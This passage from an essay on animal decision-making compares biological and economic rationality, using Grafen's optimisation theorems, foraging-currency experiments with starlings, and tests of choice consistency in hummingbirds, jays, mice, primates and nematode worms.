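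The same rule explains why mammals produce milk. Suppose again that breastfeeding takes 2 units from a mother and gives her baby 5, this time in units of reproduction. Their relatedness is 1/2, so the baby's gain counts for 2.5, more than the mother's loss, and the allele for nursing spreads. The weight of 1/2 comes from how mothers pass on their genes, not from how much they nurse, so biologists can use it to make further predictions. As the baby grows and eats other food, it benefits less from milk, and the mother should wean it once its gain drops below 4 units. She should not nurse her sister's baby for the same gain of 5 units, because their relatedness is 1/4 and the gain counts for only 1.25.

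The calculation is harder when costs and benefits don't simply add up. Suppose two sisters can drive off a hawk together but neither can do it alone. Attacking the hawk has no benefit if the other sister stays put, so B depends on how common the habit of attacking already is. Okasha and Martens (2016), in *Hamilton's rule, inclusive fitness maximization, and the goal of individual behaviour*, use two-player games to examine what an animal in a social encounter could be said to be aiming at.

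### What Grafen proved

Hamilton's rule concerns which alleles spread through a population, but a biologist who asks why a starling feeds as it does treats the individual bird as if it had a goal. Field biologists have assumed since the 1970s that the way alleles spread justifies this approach, while many mathematical geneticists have thought that it does not. Alan Grafen, a theoretical biologist at Oxford, has tried to settle the matter by proof. The simplest version is in his 2008 paper, *The simplest formal argument for fitness optimization*.

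He starts with two separate pieces of mathematics. One is the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 and which describes how the average frequency p of an allele changes from one generation to the next:

(average w) × Δp = Cov(pᵢ, wᵢ) + E(wᵢΔpᵢ)

For each individual i, pᵢ is the allele's frequency among its genes and wᵢ is the number of its eggs or sperm that end up in offspring. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the allele reproduce more. The last term accounts for any difference between the allele's frequency in a parent and in its successful eggs or sperm, and is often negligible. For the insect-finding birds, the covariance is 0.018. Dividing it by the average of 2.02 gives 0.0089, the rise from 10% to 10.9%.

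The other piece is the optimisation problem of finding which of a set of possible phenotypes (bodies or behaviours that an organism could have) scores highest on some measure of success. The problem contains no reference to genes or generations, and Grafen points out that one can write it down without claiming that any population has solved it.

A hypothetical bird shows how the two fit together. It can lay four, five or six eggs and raises on average 3, 4 or 3.5 chicks from them, so laying five is best. If every bird lays four, or every bird lays five, no allele changes in frequency. A newcomer that laid five would spread among birds that lay four, but a newcomer that laid a different number would not spread among birds that lay five. If half lay four and half lay five, the five-egg birds will make up 57% of the next generation.

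Grafen proved that changes in allele frequency and individual optimisation are linked in general, and in both directions. For example, if no allele is changing in frequency and no available alternative could spread, then every individual must be doing the best it can. *A First Formal Link between the Price Equation and an Optimization Program* (Grafen 2002) had already established links of this kind for cases where reproductive success is uncertain. In 2006, Grafen argued that individuals in social settings behave as if they were maximising inclusive fitness.

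His theorems are about individuals, and he thinks much of the earlier dispute came from overlooking this. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a theorem that many readers took to mean that a population's average fitness never falls. That claim is false except in special cases. Biologists who say that animals maximise fitness are talking about individuals, not the population's average. Trees in a forest grow tall because a short tree among tall ones gets little light. Each tree may be growing to the best height given its neighbours, even though all of them would have more energy for seeds if they all stayed short.

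### What the proof leaves out

Grafen's theorems hold even when few phenotypes are available or the genetics keep the best one from spreading. Okasha and Paternotte (2014) argue in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links* that, for this reason, the theorems don't give field biologists the support they need. A biologist who expects animals to be well designed has to assume that selection had a wide range of phenotypes to work on and that the genetics allowed the best one to take over.

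Sickle-cell disease shows how genetics can prevent selection from maximising fitness. One copy of the sickle-cell allele protects people against severe malaria, while two copies cause the disease, so where malaria is common it is best to have one copy. But when both parents have one copy, on average only half their children will, so selection can never produce a population in which everyone has one. Grafen's theorems remain true in this case, and would still be true if every trait worked like this and hardly any organism was well designed.

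Grafen calls such cases exceptional. Okasha and Paternotte ask how he knows, since genes often affect fitness in combination. They accept that the success of research on animal behaviour may be good evidence that these complications seldom matter much. But then that success, rather than the theorems, justifies the assumption. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Grafen admitted "some overselling" of the project in a 2014 reply to his commentators, particularly over whether it claimed to cover all organic design.

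Another difficulty arises when the best behaviour depends on what others do. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, yellow-throated males sneak matings on the orange males' large territories, and blue-throated males guard their mates well enough to keep the yellow ones out. Each type does well when the type it beats is common, so the proportions of the three cycle and no type is best for long. Okasha and Paternotte doubt that the comparison with a maximising agent can work for games like this, because selection does not always lead a population to a stable strategy even when one exists.

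The philosopher Jonathan Birch also concludes, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* (2015), that Grafen's results do not establish a general principle of maximisation. He suggests looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, and then showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. This seems the right way to judge B-rationality. When a starling feeds alone, its success does not depend on what other starlings do. The ability to feed efficiently probably also depends on many genes, so a problem with one gene is unlikely to prevent improvement. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the starling feeds well, though nobody has proved it.

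### Walking or flying for food

In *From fitness to utility*, the philosopher Sterelny notes that models of fitness and of utility use very similar mathematics but differ in what is maximised and in what fits actions to that end. In the economic models the agent's own reasoning fits its actions to the end, while in the biological ones natural selection has done so over many generations, and an animal needn't know anything about fitness.

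The bird can't guide its minute-to-minute choices by their effect on its offspring because, as Bateson points out, the effect of a single meal appears far too late. Biologists therefore assume that selection has favoured animals that maximise a currency they can register while feeding. This is usually taken to be the net rate of energy gain (energy gained minus energy spent, divided by time). More energy allows more growth and reproduction, and quicker feeding leaves time for other activities.

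Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik compared this currency with two others in *To walk or to fly?* (2001). Each of four starlings could earn the same food reward by walking or by flying. Walking uses less energy, but flying brings in food faster. The researchers set the amount of flight needed for a reward at 11 levels. At each level they adjusted the amount of walking until the bird had no preference between the two, a procedure called titration. Each currency predicts a different amount of walking at that point.

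Let S be the energy in a reward, and let f and w be the seconds the bird spends flying and walking to earn it. Let m_f and m_w be the energy the bird uses per second while flying and while walking.

If the bird maximises its gross rate of gain, it ignores what it spends. It is indifferent when S/w = S/f, so

w = f

If it maximises its net rate, it is indifferent when (S − m_w w)/w = (S − m_f f)/f. This simplifies to S/w − m_w = S/f − m_f, so

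w = 1/(1/f + (m_w − m_f)/S)

If it maximises efficiency, the energy gained for each unit spent, it is indifferent when S/(m_w w) = S/(m_f f), so

w = (m_f/m_w) f

Suppose a bird can get a reward of 100 joules by walking, which uses 2 joules per second, or by flying, which uses 12. If the flight takes 5 seconds, a bird that maximises its gross rate of energy gain should accept up to 5 seconds of walking instead. A bird that maximises its net rate should accept up to 10 seconds. Flying then gives a net gain of 40 joules in 5 seconds and walking gives 80 joules in 10 seconds, both 8 joules per second. A bird that maximises efficiency, the energy gained per joule spent, should accept up to 30 seconds, because it then spends 60 joules per reward either way.

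| Flying time per reward | Gross rate | Net rate | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 2 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| 5 s | 5 s | 10 s | 30 s |
| 8 s | 8 s | 40 s | 48 s |

The table gives the walking time that each currency predicts at the indifference point. One flight level would not have been enough to distinguish the three currencies, because the prediction for net rate is close to that for gross rate when flights are short and close to that for efficiency when they are long. The predictions for gross rate and efficiency rise in a straight line as flights get longer, while the prediction for net rate curves upwards.

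The starlings' indifference points fitted net rate much better than the other two currencies. *Optimal foraging and beyond* (Bautista et al., 1998) reports an earlier experiment in which caged starlings could get food only by walking or flying. Their choices also fitted net rate, but not efficiency. That study estimated the power used in flight itself at 45.5 to 52.3 watts, far more than the 12 watts in the illustration.

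None of the currencies explained how long the birds rested. They fed for only a fraction of the time available, although more feeding would have brought them more energy. *To walk or to fly?* offers two explanations. The danger from predators may differ between feeding and resting but be much the same for walking and flying, so it would affect how long a bird feeds but not whether it walks or flies. Or the cause may be psychological, since the birds had to do a fixed amount of work for each reward, while in nature the amount varies unpredictably. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, so it supports net rate only for the choice between walking and flying.

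### Choosing the currency afterwards

In his 2006 chapter Kacelnik conceded that the researchers had settled on net rate as the currency by looking at the birds' choices. That sounds like the way an economist infers utility from choices. If a biologist may pick whichever currency fits the behaviour, B-rationality seems to differ from E-rationality only in name.

Foraging researchers usually work the other way round, as Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) explained, by proposing a currency because of its likely effects on fitness and then testing it. The walk-or-fly experiment combined the two approaches. The researchers started with three currencies, each of which gave a definite prediction at every flight level, and all three could have failed. An economist who can choose any utility function that rises with more of each good runs much less risk of being wrong. But the researchers still used the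 birds' choices to select the currency, and nobody checked whether starlings that maximise net rate leave more offspring.

A better test is whether the same currency also predicts behaviour in other situations. Suppose a small bird can pick insects off twigs, which uses 2 watts, or hover to catch them, which uses 12 watts but brings in food twice as fast. If picking yields 15 joules a second, the net gain is 15 − 2 = 13 from picking and 30 − 12 = 18 from hovering. If food is scarce and picking yields only 5, picking gains a net 3 joules a second and hovering loses 2. A bird that maximises its net rate of energy gain should therefore hover when food is plentiful and pick when it is scarce.

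Norberg (2021), in *Test of theory of foraging mode*, found this pattern in goldcrests, which he watched for eight years in a Swedish spruce forest. Between 70% and 86% of the resident birds die between early November and early March, so efficient feeding probably matters a great deal for their fitness. This is stronger support than the starlings alone give, because the prediction came from the theory and the birds were living in the conditions they had evolved in.

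But net rate doesn't suit every animal. A worker bee loading nectar may do better to maximise efficiency. Higginson and Gilbert (2004) added wing wear to the calculation for honeybees, and their model came close to predicting how bees with more or less damaged wings choose flowers. A biologist who changes currency needs a reason like this from the animal's way of life, because otherwise the new currency only redescribes the animal's choices.

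### The list of possible actions

Kacelnik also conceded that biologists assume which actions are available to the animal. An optimum is the best of those assumed actions. Grafen's theorems likewise take the set of actions as given.

Whether an animal's behaviour counts as maximising fitness can depend on which options it is assumed to have. A small bird that raises a cuckoo's chick is making a disastrous mistake if it could throw the chick out instead. But if the bird can't tell the chicks apart, its only options may be to feed everything in the nest or nothing, and then feeding everything is best. Biologists therefore need to know what the bird can distinguish before they can judge whether it has failed.

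Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, describe how researchers make assumptions about the environment, the available actions and their effects on fitness, then revise one or more of these assumptions when the data don't fit. They admit that biologists often explain away a poor fit by supposing a mental process that nobody has tested. They propose studying these processes directly, and compare leaving them out to conchology, which studies the shells of molluscs and discards the soft parts.

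### Useless information

Kacelnik also conceded that no creature is fit in every circumstance. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) reports an experiment in which starlings did very badly.

A starling chose between two keys by pecking one. The informative key led to food 20% of the time, and when pecked it immediately turned one colour if food was coming and another if it was not. The uninformative key led to food 50% of the time, but its colours did not indicate whether food was coming. With either key the bird had to wait ten seconds, and knowing the outcome early did not let it change anything. Thomas Zentall and his colleagues had already found that pigeons prefer the informative key in this kind of experiment.

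The six starlings in the analysis soon did the same. In the last three sessions of the first phase they chose the informative key 99.9% of the time, and so lost 60% of the food they could have had. The researchers then lowered that key's chance of giving food. At 15% and even 10%, the birds still nearly always chose it, though at 10% they were losing 80% of the available food. At 5% they chose it about three-quarters of the time, and they switched to the other key only when the informative key never gave food.

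The birds understood the odds. When the researchers let them choose directly between the colours that normally appeared after a choice, the birds took the colour that meant certain food over the uncertain ones more than 80% of the time. They chose the colour that meant no food only about 5% of the time.

An economist need not call a bird irrational for always picking the informative key, because its choices are consistent and people also like to get news early. Vasconcelos and colleagues call the choice irrational because the bird gets less food than it could.

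Their explanation is that information about a failed hunt is useful in nature. A predator that sees its prey is certain to escape can give up and look for something else, but a bird in the experiment has to sit through the ten seconds regardless. If it could give up, then in ten choices of the informative key it would wait for food twice and drop the other eight at once, getting two rewards in 20 seconds of waiting, or one every 10 seconds. In ten choices of the other key, it would get five rewards in 100 seconds, or one every 20 seconds. Lowering the odds on the informative key does not change its rate of one reward every 10 seconds, because a rarer reward also means less waiting. This would explain why the birds hardly noticed when the odds got worse.

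Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this explanation on new groups of starlings. For one group, the informative key gave its signal only at the end of the ten seconds, too late to save any time. These birds almost never chose it, as the explanation predicts. For another group, the researchers removed the colour that announced food but kept the one that announced no food. If the birds had been choosing the informative key because they enjoyed seeing the food colour, they should have lost interest in the key. They avoided it for a few sessions but then came to choose it 97.7% of the time, so they got less food as they learned more about the experiment.

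This explanation is incomplete because the calculation above leaves out the 25 seconds between trials, which correspond to the time a wild bird spends searching. If we include them, ten choices of the informative key take 250 + 20 = 270 seconds and bring two rewards, or one every 135 seconds. Ten choices of the other key take 250 + 100 = 350 seconds and bring five, or one every 70 seconds. The paper says the birds' preferences would maximise their gains if they could use the information, but even a bird that could give up at once when no reward was coming should choose the uninformative key, unless the search takes less than about 3.3 seconds.

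The birds must therefore be ignoring the search time too, as Vasconcelos and colleagues say. They argue that an animal learns how good a signal is compared with its surroundings in general, so the search time, which is the same for both keys, cancels out when the bird compares them. They add that wild animals mostly come across prey one at a time and have to decide whether to pursue it or keep looking, so selection may have had little chance to improve how they choose between two options side by side. Consistent with this, how quickly a bird pecked each key when that key appeared alone predicted which one it would choose when it saw both.

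Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that a bird's failure in the laboratory can show what its mind is adapted to, and so supports the study of optimal behaviour. They also answer Gigerenzer's complaint that real creatures can't do the calculations that optimisation requires. On their view, natural selection does the optimising, and the bird needs only the resulting habits.

Kacelnik defines B-rationality relative to a relevant set of circumstances, which someone has to choose. If biologists could dismiss the conditions in any cage as irrelevant whenever the birds did badly there, no experiment could ever show that an animal was not B-rational. The 2015 study partly avoids this problem, because the researchers correctly predicted that a late signal would reverse the birds' preference. But they did not measure how often wild starlings meet a hopeless case they can abandon, or how long they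 search between meals. Those measurements would show whether a preference for early news gains starlings more food in the wild than it loses them.

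## Do animals choose consistently?

The starlings that gave up food for early information were consistent, choosing the informative key almost every time. Other animals seem to have chosen inconsistently. Bateson, Healy and Hurly reported in *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (2002) that the few experiments they knew of on whether animals meet the economists' conditions had all found irrational choices. Researchers have since found plenty of consistent choices too, and some argue that animals can look irrational because they are hungrier in one test than in another.

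### Hummingbirds, honeybees and jays

Hurly and Oseen (1999), in *Context-dependent, risk-sensitive foraging preferences in wild rufous hummingbirds*, offered the birds three types of artificial flower, each holding 30 microlitres of sugar solution on average. One type always held that amount, while the other two varied, with coefficients of variation (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) of 33.3% and 66.6%. The coefficient would be 33.3%, for example, if half the flowers held 20 microlitres and half held 40, and about twice that if half held 10 and half held 50.

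The birds preferred the less variable type when only two were available, but the middle one when all three were. No fixed ranking fits both results, because a bird that likes the constant flowers best in every pair should also like them best out of three. According to Bateson and colleagues, only four birds faced both kinds of choice, but all four violated regularity by giving the middle type a larger share of their visits when there were three types than when there were two.

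Bateson and colleagues then ran a decoy experiment on 16 wild hummingbirds, modelled on research with shoppers. People tend to choose a product more often when experimenters add a decoy that is worse than it in every respect but better than its rival in at least one. The hummingbirds chose between a small, strong drink (15 microlitres of 40% sugar) and a large, weak one (45 microlitres of 30% sugar). The decoy, 10 microlitres of 35% sugar, was smaller and weaker than the strong drink but stronger than the large one. If the birds behaved like shoppers, adding the decoy should have made them choose the small, strong drink more often.

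The decoy shifted the hummingbirds toward the large, weak drink. Seven of the 16 birds violated regularity, six of them by giving the large drink a bigger share of their visits when the decoy was there. As a group, the birds ranked the three drinks in the same order with or without the decoy, so only the strength of their preferences changed. This is evidence against the idea that a hummingbird gives each flower a fixed value, but it doesn't show that hummingbirds make the same mistake as shoppers.

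Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002) found that honeybees and grey jays also changed their relative preference between two options when a third appeared (*Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*). Researchers have tested both species for transitivity too, which they state in terms of frequencies because an animal rarely picks the same option every time. Under the weak version, an animal that usually picks A over B, and B over C, should usually pick A over C. Under the strong version, it should pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B, and at least as often as it picks B over C. Bateson and colleagues report that some honeybees and jays broke even the weak version when the options differed in two respects.

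A simple rule can produce such a circle. Suppose a bird takes the nearer pile unless the farther one has at least two more raisins. The options are one raisin nearby, two farther off and three farther still. The bird prefers one raisin to two, and two to three, but prefers three to one.

Another jay experiment tested whether past choices affect later ones. Some jays made 25 choices between one raisin and three, with both options half a metre inside a tube. Others made 25 choices between two single raisins at the same depth. Then all the jays chose between one raisin 0.3 metres inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 metres inside, where a jay presumably feels less safe. The jays that had seen only single raisins were more willing to go deep for three, which suggested that a jay's valuation depends on what it has seen before. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), who describe the experiment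 in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, dispute this conclusion.

### A hungry chooser and a full one

Schuck-Paim and colleagues imagine a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her preferences go in a circle, but nobody would call her irrational, because she was hungry when she made the first choice and full when she made the last. Consistency conditions apply only while the chooser's state stays the same.

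This is easier to arrange with people, because an experimenter can tell them the options. An animal has to learn about food by eating it, and the training can change how hungry it is. By the final test, the jays that had chosen between one raisin and three had collected about 62 raisins each, while the others had collected about 25.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested whether such differences could produce apparent contradictions in starlings' choices. The birds pecked coloured keys, each giving a fixed amount of food after a fixed delay. Two keys were good options, one with a larger meal and the other with a quicker meal, and two were decoys. The last column of the table includes the 60-second wait after every meal.

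| Option | Food | Delay | Food per second of delay | Food per minute overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger meal | 5 units | 10 s | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quicker meal | 2 units | 4 s | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 units | 20 s | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 unit | 4 s | 0.25 | 0.9 |

Food per second of delay is a good guide to what starlings find attractive, and by that measure the decoys were equally poor. But the slow decoy gave four times as much food per minute as the small one, so a starling that trained with it ate more. (The slow decoy even gave more food per minute than the quicker meal, so it was inferior to that meal only by the measure that starlings seem to use.)

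Theories based on human decoy effects predict that the slow decoy will make the larger meal more attractive, since the larger meal offers the same food in half the time. Hunger had the opposite effect in an experiment without decoys. Ten birds chose between the larger meal and the quicker one, and the researchers gave them as much free food as they would have eaten by choosing one or the other decoy a quarter of the time. The birds generally preferred the larger meal, but the preference was stronger when they got less free food (F = 12.1, p < 0.008). F compares the difference between the two conditions with the unexplained variation, and is usually around 1 when the condition has no effect.

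Next, six birds trained with the actual decoys. They too seemed to like the larger meal more when the decoy was the small one, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance (F = 7.4, p = 0.06). Another six had the same training, but the researchers gave them extra food so that they ate the same amount with either decoy. These birds' preferences did not differ detectably between the decoys (F = 0.2, p = 0.68).

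In some trials the birds could also choose a decoy. Within a treatment, where the birds' intake was the same, the decoy made no significant difference to how either group chose between the good options. Choices seemed contradictory only in the group without extra food, and only when the researchers compared two-option choices from one treatment with three-option choices from the other. In that comparison, the quicker meal got a significantly larger share of the choices when there was a third option (p = 0.049), which would normally count as a breach of regularity. A second breach that the researchers had predicted was not significant.

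Schuck-Paim and colleagues explain the effect of hunger by diminishing returns. If the value of a bird's reserves is the square root of their size, a meal of five units is worth 0.41 more than a meal of two to a bird with 10 units in reserve (√15 − √12), but only 0.23 more to a bird with 40 (√45 − √42). A well-fed bird therefore loses less by choosing the smaller meal, and may choose it more often. Well-fed birds also took longer to start pecking, so they may simply have been less attentive.

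The experiment is good evidence that hunger can make choices look inconsistent. It is weaker evidence that decoys have no effect of their own, because a modest effect could easily be missed with only six birds. The two groups were also analysed separately, and a nearly significant result in one group but not the other does not show that the groups differ. The within-treatment comparisons are more persuasive because each bird served as its own control, though they too involved only six birds per group.

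### Whether hunger explains the earlier results

Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that the jays with 25 raisins were in effect hungrier than those with 62, and so had more reason to take a risk for three more. This explanation is plausible, but another experiment with grey jays is evidence against it. Nevai and colleagues (2007) discuss jays that became more willing to accept danger for food after receiving extra food for their hoards. They call the result counterintuitive and build a model in which the birds' state explains it. If jays with bigger hoards take more risks, hoard size alone would have made the 62-raisin group bolder than the 25-raisin group, but it was more cautious.

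Hunger could also explain the hummingbirds' reaction to the decoy. The large, weak drink gave a net 92 joules per second, the small, strong one about 82, and the decoy about 60. If a bird divided its feeding time equally between the first two and then spent a fifth of its time on the decoy, its intake would fall from about 87 joules per second to about 81. If hungrier birds care more about getting the better drink, that would explain why they chose the large one more often. But nobody checked whether the birds were hungrier, and they could have made up for the lost energy by feeding more often.

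This explanation works less well for Hurly and Oseen's flowers, because all three types held the same amount on average, so adding one didn't lower what a bird could expect to eat. Hunger does affect how hummingbirds respond to variable flowers. The laboratory that studies them reports in Cognition in the Wild's *Risk Sensitivity* (2015) that poor rewards before or during a test make the birds avoid variability more. In the thesis *Risk-sensitive foraging in rufous hummingbirds (Selasphorus Rufus)* (2005), birds close to starvation preferred flowers with no variability, while birds with nearly enough energy to reproduce preferred variable ones. A run of unlucky flowers could therefore change a bird's preference, but it is not clear why all four birds would change in the same direction when the third type appeared.

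Schuck-Paim and colleagues admit that the direction of such effects is hard to predict. Hunger made their starlings favour the larger, later meal, whereas other researchers have found that it makes animals more impatient. An explanation that fits either result is of little use unless researchers measure or control the animal's state, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues recommend. They do not claim that state explains every inconsistency in animal choice.

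### Mice and monkeys

Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017), in *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, tested 15 mice in cages with four water dispensers that identified each mouse by an implanted chip. Depending on the experiment, the dispensers differed either in how much water they gave (22, 19, 14 or 6 microlitres) or in how often they gave any (80%, 70%, 50% or 20% of visits). Each mouse typically made nearly 600 visits per session. The researchers found no violations of transitivity, regularity or independence of irrelevant alternatives. They argue that animals usually choose consistently when experimenters properly control the animals' physical state and information.

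But the mice had an easier problem than the hummingbirds. A mouse will pass all these tests if it can tell more water from less and prefers more. The hummingbirds in the decoy experiment had to trade volume against concentration, and the jays had to trade raisins against danger. Rivalan and colleagues point out that, with one exception, researchers had found breaches only when the options differed in more than one respect. The circle in the imaginary example of the bird and the raisins also depends on comparing two things, distance and number.

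Bateson (2002) had starlings choose between constant and variable amounts of food and found no overall evidence that they broke transitivity or regularity. However, they preferred their favourite to their second choice more strongly when a third option was present. That breaks only the stricter rule that the ratio between two options' shares of choices should stay the same whatever other options are present.

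Monkeys can be inconsistent even when experimenters control how hungry they are. Yamada (2017), in *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates*, offered six marmosets every possible pair from five foods, such as banana and white bread, under three feeding schedules. He counted how often their choices among three foods formed a circle, with A chosen over B, B over C and C over A. Random choices would form a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are circles. The figure was 15.8% for sated monkeys, 15.4% for monkeys in between and 5.4% for hungry ones. In an earlier study, the figure for humans was 4%.

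The marmosets' liking for each food did not change detectably between schedules. Hunger seems to have made them pick the food they liked better more reliably. The sated monkeys' circular choices may therefore have been lapses by animals that did not much care what they ate. When sated, the monkeys ate neither food in 10% of trials, compared with under 1% when hungry, although three of the six monkeys accounted for all the refusals.

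Some choices look irrational because an experimenter has assumed too much about what the animal wants. In *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025) let 12 capuchins choose between a favourite food alone and the same food plus a less preferred item. As a group, the monkeys preferred the larger offer. But when they liked the extra item much less and trials were 10 seconds apart, eight of the 12 showed no clear preference. With 30 seconds between trials, the number fell to five.

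One explanation is that eating the poor food delays the next chance of getting the favourite. A monkey may also give the poor food no value, in which case its indifference is consistent and breaks only the assumption that more food is better. The same paper mentions that capuchins have shown decoy effects in earlier experiments, so this explanation may not cover all their odd choices.

### A worm with 302 neurons

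Katzen and colleagues tested whether the choices of the microscopic worm *C. elegans* satisfy GARP, the condition economists use to check whether purchases at different prices fit a utility function. They clamped each worm by the middle at the border between two streams carrying different species of bacteria, leaving it free to swing its head into either. Worms grow somewhat faster on one species than on the other.

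A worm feeds by contracting its throat, and the researchers treated contractions as money. Halving the density of one species doubled its price, because the worm needed twice as many contractions to eat the same amount. Electrodes recorded the contractions for 12 minutes while a camera recorded which stream the worm's head was in.

The researchers offered the worms seven combinations of prices. The worms ate a larger share of either species as its relative price fell, and they used most of their contractions on the poorer food when the better one was scarce enough. Their choices did not violate GARP, whether or not they had already learned about both foods. Katzen and colleagues did not report Afriat efficiency scores, but a record with no violations scores a perfect 1.

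This test was not very demanding. Each worm faced only one combination of prices, so no worm could contradict itself, and the researchers had to test group averages. Simulated worms that chose at random also passed 87% of the time on the seven combinations used. On a set of 11 combinations that economists have used with people, random choosers passed only 6% of the time. Katzen and colleagues did not test worms on that set, but they used their data to predict how worms would choose and estimated at least a 98% chance of no violations.

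They also explain how such a simple animal could be so consistent. They prove that, with two goods, a chooser will satisfy GARP if the share of spending on a good never falls as that good becomes relatively cheaper. The fruit buyer who scored 7/8 broke this rule by spending three-quarters of her money on oranges when they cost twice as much as apples, but only a quarter when they cost half as much. A worm can follow the rule without knowing prices or budgets, by keeping its head longer in whichever stream has become relatively richer.

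Katzen and colleagues could not say what the worms were maximising. To eat as much as possible, a worm would have stayed in the denser stream, and to grow as fast as possible, it would have done nearly the same. Instead, the worms ate a mixture. They may benefit from variety, be checking for something better on the other side, or be unable to turn their heads quickly enough. They pass the test for E-rationality, but it is unclear whether their choices serve their fitness.

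Four years earlier, Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019) had reported in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* that the same species can make circular choices. They put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with a different smell or taste on each side. They used seven substances at various strengths, plus a blank, and tested all 378 possible pairs of these options. In more than 85% of pairs, most worms went to the option that was more attractive when tested against the blank, so their preferences mostly formed a ranking. But the worms preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

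A group can have circular preferences even if each member is consistent. Suppose a third of the worms rank three smells in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To rule this out, Iwanir and colleagues retested the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most of them now chose diacetyl, so they did not have a stable preference for trimethylthiazole.

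The circle seems to come from one smell interfering with another. When the air in the dish contained a little diacetyl, trimethylthiazole attracted fewer worms, and at moderate levels of diacetyl the worms avoided trimethylthiazole. Trimethylthiazole in the air did not make diacetyl less attractive. Recordings showed a similar imbalance in one pair of sensory neurons, whose activity makes a worm turn. These neurons responded more strongly to trimethylthiazole when diacetyl was present, but trimethylthiazole did not strengthen their response to diacetyl.

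These results are compatible with those of Katzen and colleagues. Circular preferences need at least three kinds of option, and the feeding experiment had only two. If one food's smell changed the worms' response to the other, it did so in every test, because both foods were always present. The worm can therefore trade two foods against each other consistently and still have no single ranking of all smells. Katzen and colleagues recommend repeating their test with other pairs of bacteria.

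### How common contradictions are

Morgan and colleagues (2012) list reports of choices that depend on the other options in mammals, birds, social insects and slime moulds. Rivalan and colleagues cite consistent choices by monkeys, ants and birds, and Katzen and colleagues cite an experiment in which male fruit flies' choices among females from ten strains formed a perfect ranking. These lists show that both consistent and inconsistent choices are widespread, but they are a poor guide to how often an animal contradicts itself, because many experimenters choose options that are likely to produce inconsistent choices. Bateson and colleagues picked drinks of similar value because decoys seem to affect people most when the original options are close in value. Iwanir and colleagues adjusted the strengths of three smells until they found a reliable circle of preferences, with A preferred to B,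 B to C, and C to A.

The best figures are for transitivity, and they show fairly few violations. Iwanir and colleagues could confidently classify 243 sets of three substances, and 3% of these formed a complete circle, though they caution that such percentages depend on the substances chosen. The rate for the hungry marmosets was similar, at 5.4%. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, cite analyses of human and animal data in which violations were relatively scarce. They propose that researchers who rank an animal's preferences should also report the proportion of its choices that are intransitive, and they expect more circles when the options are close in value.

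It is harder to say how often an extra option changes an animal's preferences when its hunger stays the same. The starlings in the controlled experiment showed no such effect, but there were only six of them. Rivalan and colleagues' claim that consistency is the norm is therefore better supported for transitivity than for choices with an extra option. Repeating the hummingbird decoy experiment, with extra food to make up for what the birds lose because of the decoy, would be a good test of whether the claim also holds for those choices.

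## Can natural selection favour inconsistent choice?

Kacelnik thought that any biologically rational (B-rational) animal must also be economically rational (E-rational). Economic rationality only requires an animal to maximise something consistently, and a B-rational animal consistently maximises its inclusive fitness. Berg and Gigerenzer explain that, on his definition, biological rationality is economic rationality with an added constraint, because biology fixes what the animal has to maximise. An E-rational agent need not be B-rational, since an addict can make perfectly consistent choices that ruin his life.

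Huneman and Martens (2017), in *The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours*, show how to turn the economists' theory into a theory of well-adapted animals by replacing utility with fitness, and the chooser's beliefs with the true probabilities of whatever affects its fitness. The hummingbirds and jays that seemed to choose inconsistently would then also have failed to maximise their fitness.

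The argument that natural selection favours consistent choice concerns outcomes, but experimenters record choices between options, such as flowers or raisins. An animal that maximises fitness has to rank outcomes consistently. It will rank flowers consistently only if each flower always leads to the same outcome, whatever else is on offer.

Female ruffs, which are wading birds, do worse when they obey the constant-ratio rule, under which adding an option must not change the ratio between the other two options' shares of choices. Kacelnik and two colleagues gave this example, and Berg and Gigerenzer cite it to show that obeying a consistency rule can harm an animal. It also implies that the fittest females break the rule, but this isn't enough to refute Kacelnik's argument. The constant-ratio rule is stricter than E-rationality, as the example of the shop that stocked a near-copy of its better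 camera showed, so an animal can break the rule and still be E-rational. A stronger counterexample would be a case in which the fittest animals break transitivity or regularity.

### How an unchosen option can matter

An animal can't look for other food while it eats. Suppose a food item contains E units of energy and takes h seconds to eat, and the animal could otherwise gain γ units per second. By eating the item, the animal gives up γh units it could have gained elsewhere, so its net gain is E − γh.

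An invented example shows how this can reverse a choice. A bird can take item A, which has 6 units and takes 10 seconds, or item B, which has 16 units and takes 40 seconds. The item it leaves will be gone by the time it finishes the other. If there is little other food and γ is 0.1, A is worth 6 − 1 = 5 and B is worth 16 − 4 = 12, so the bird should take B. If there is also a berry bush that yields 0.4 units per second for as long as the bird stays, A is worth 6 − 4 = 2 and B is worth 16 − 16 = 0, so the bird should take A and then go to the bush. It then gets 6 + 12 = 18 units in 40 seconds, compared with 16 from B.

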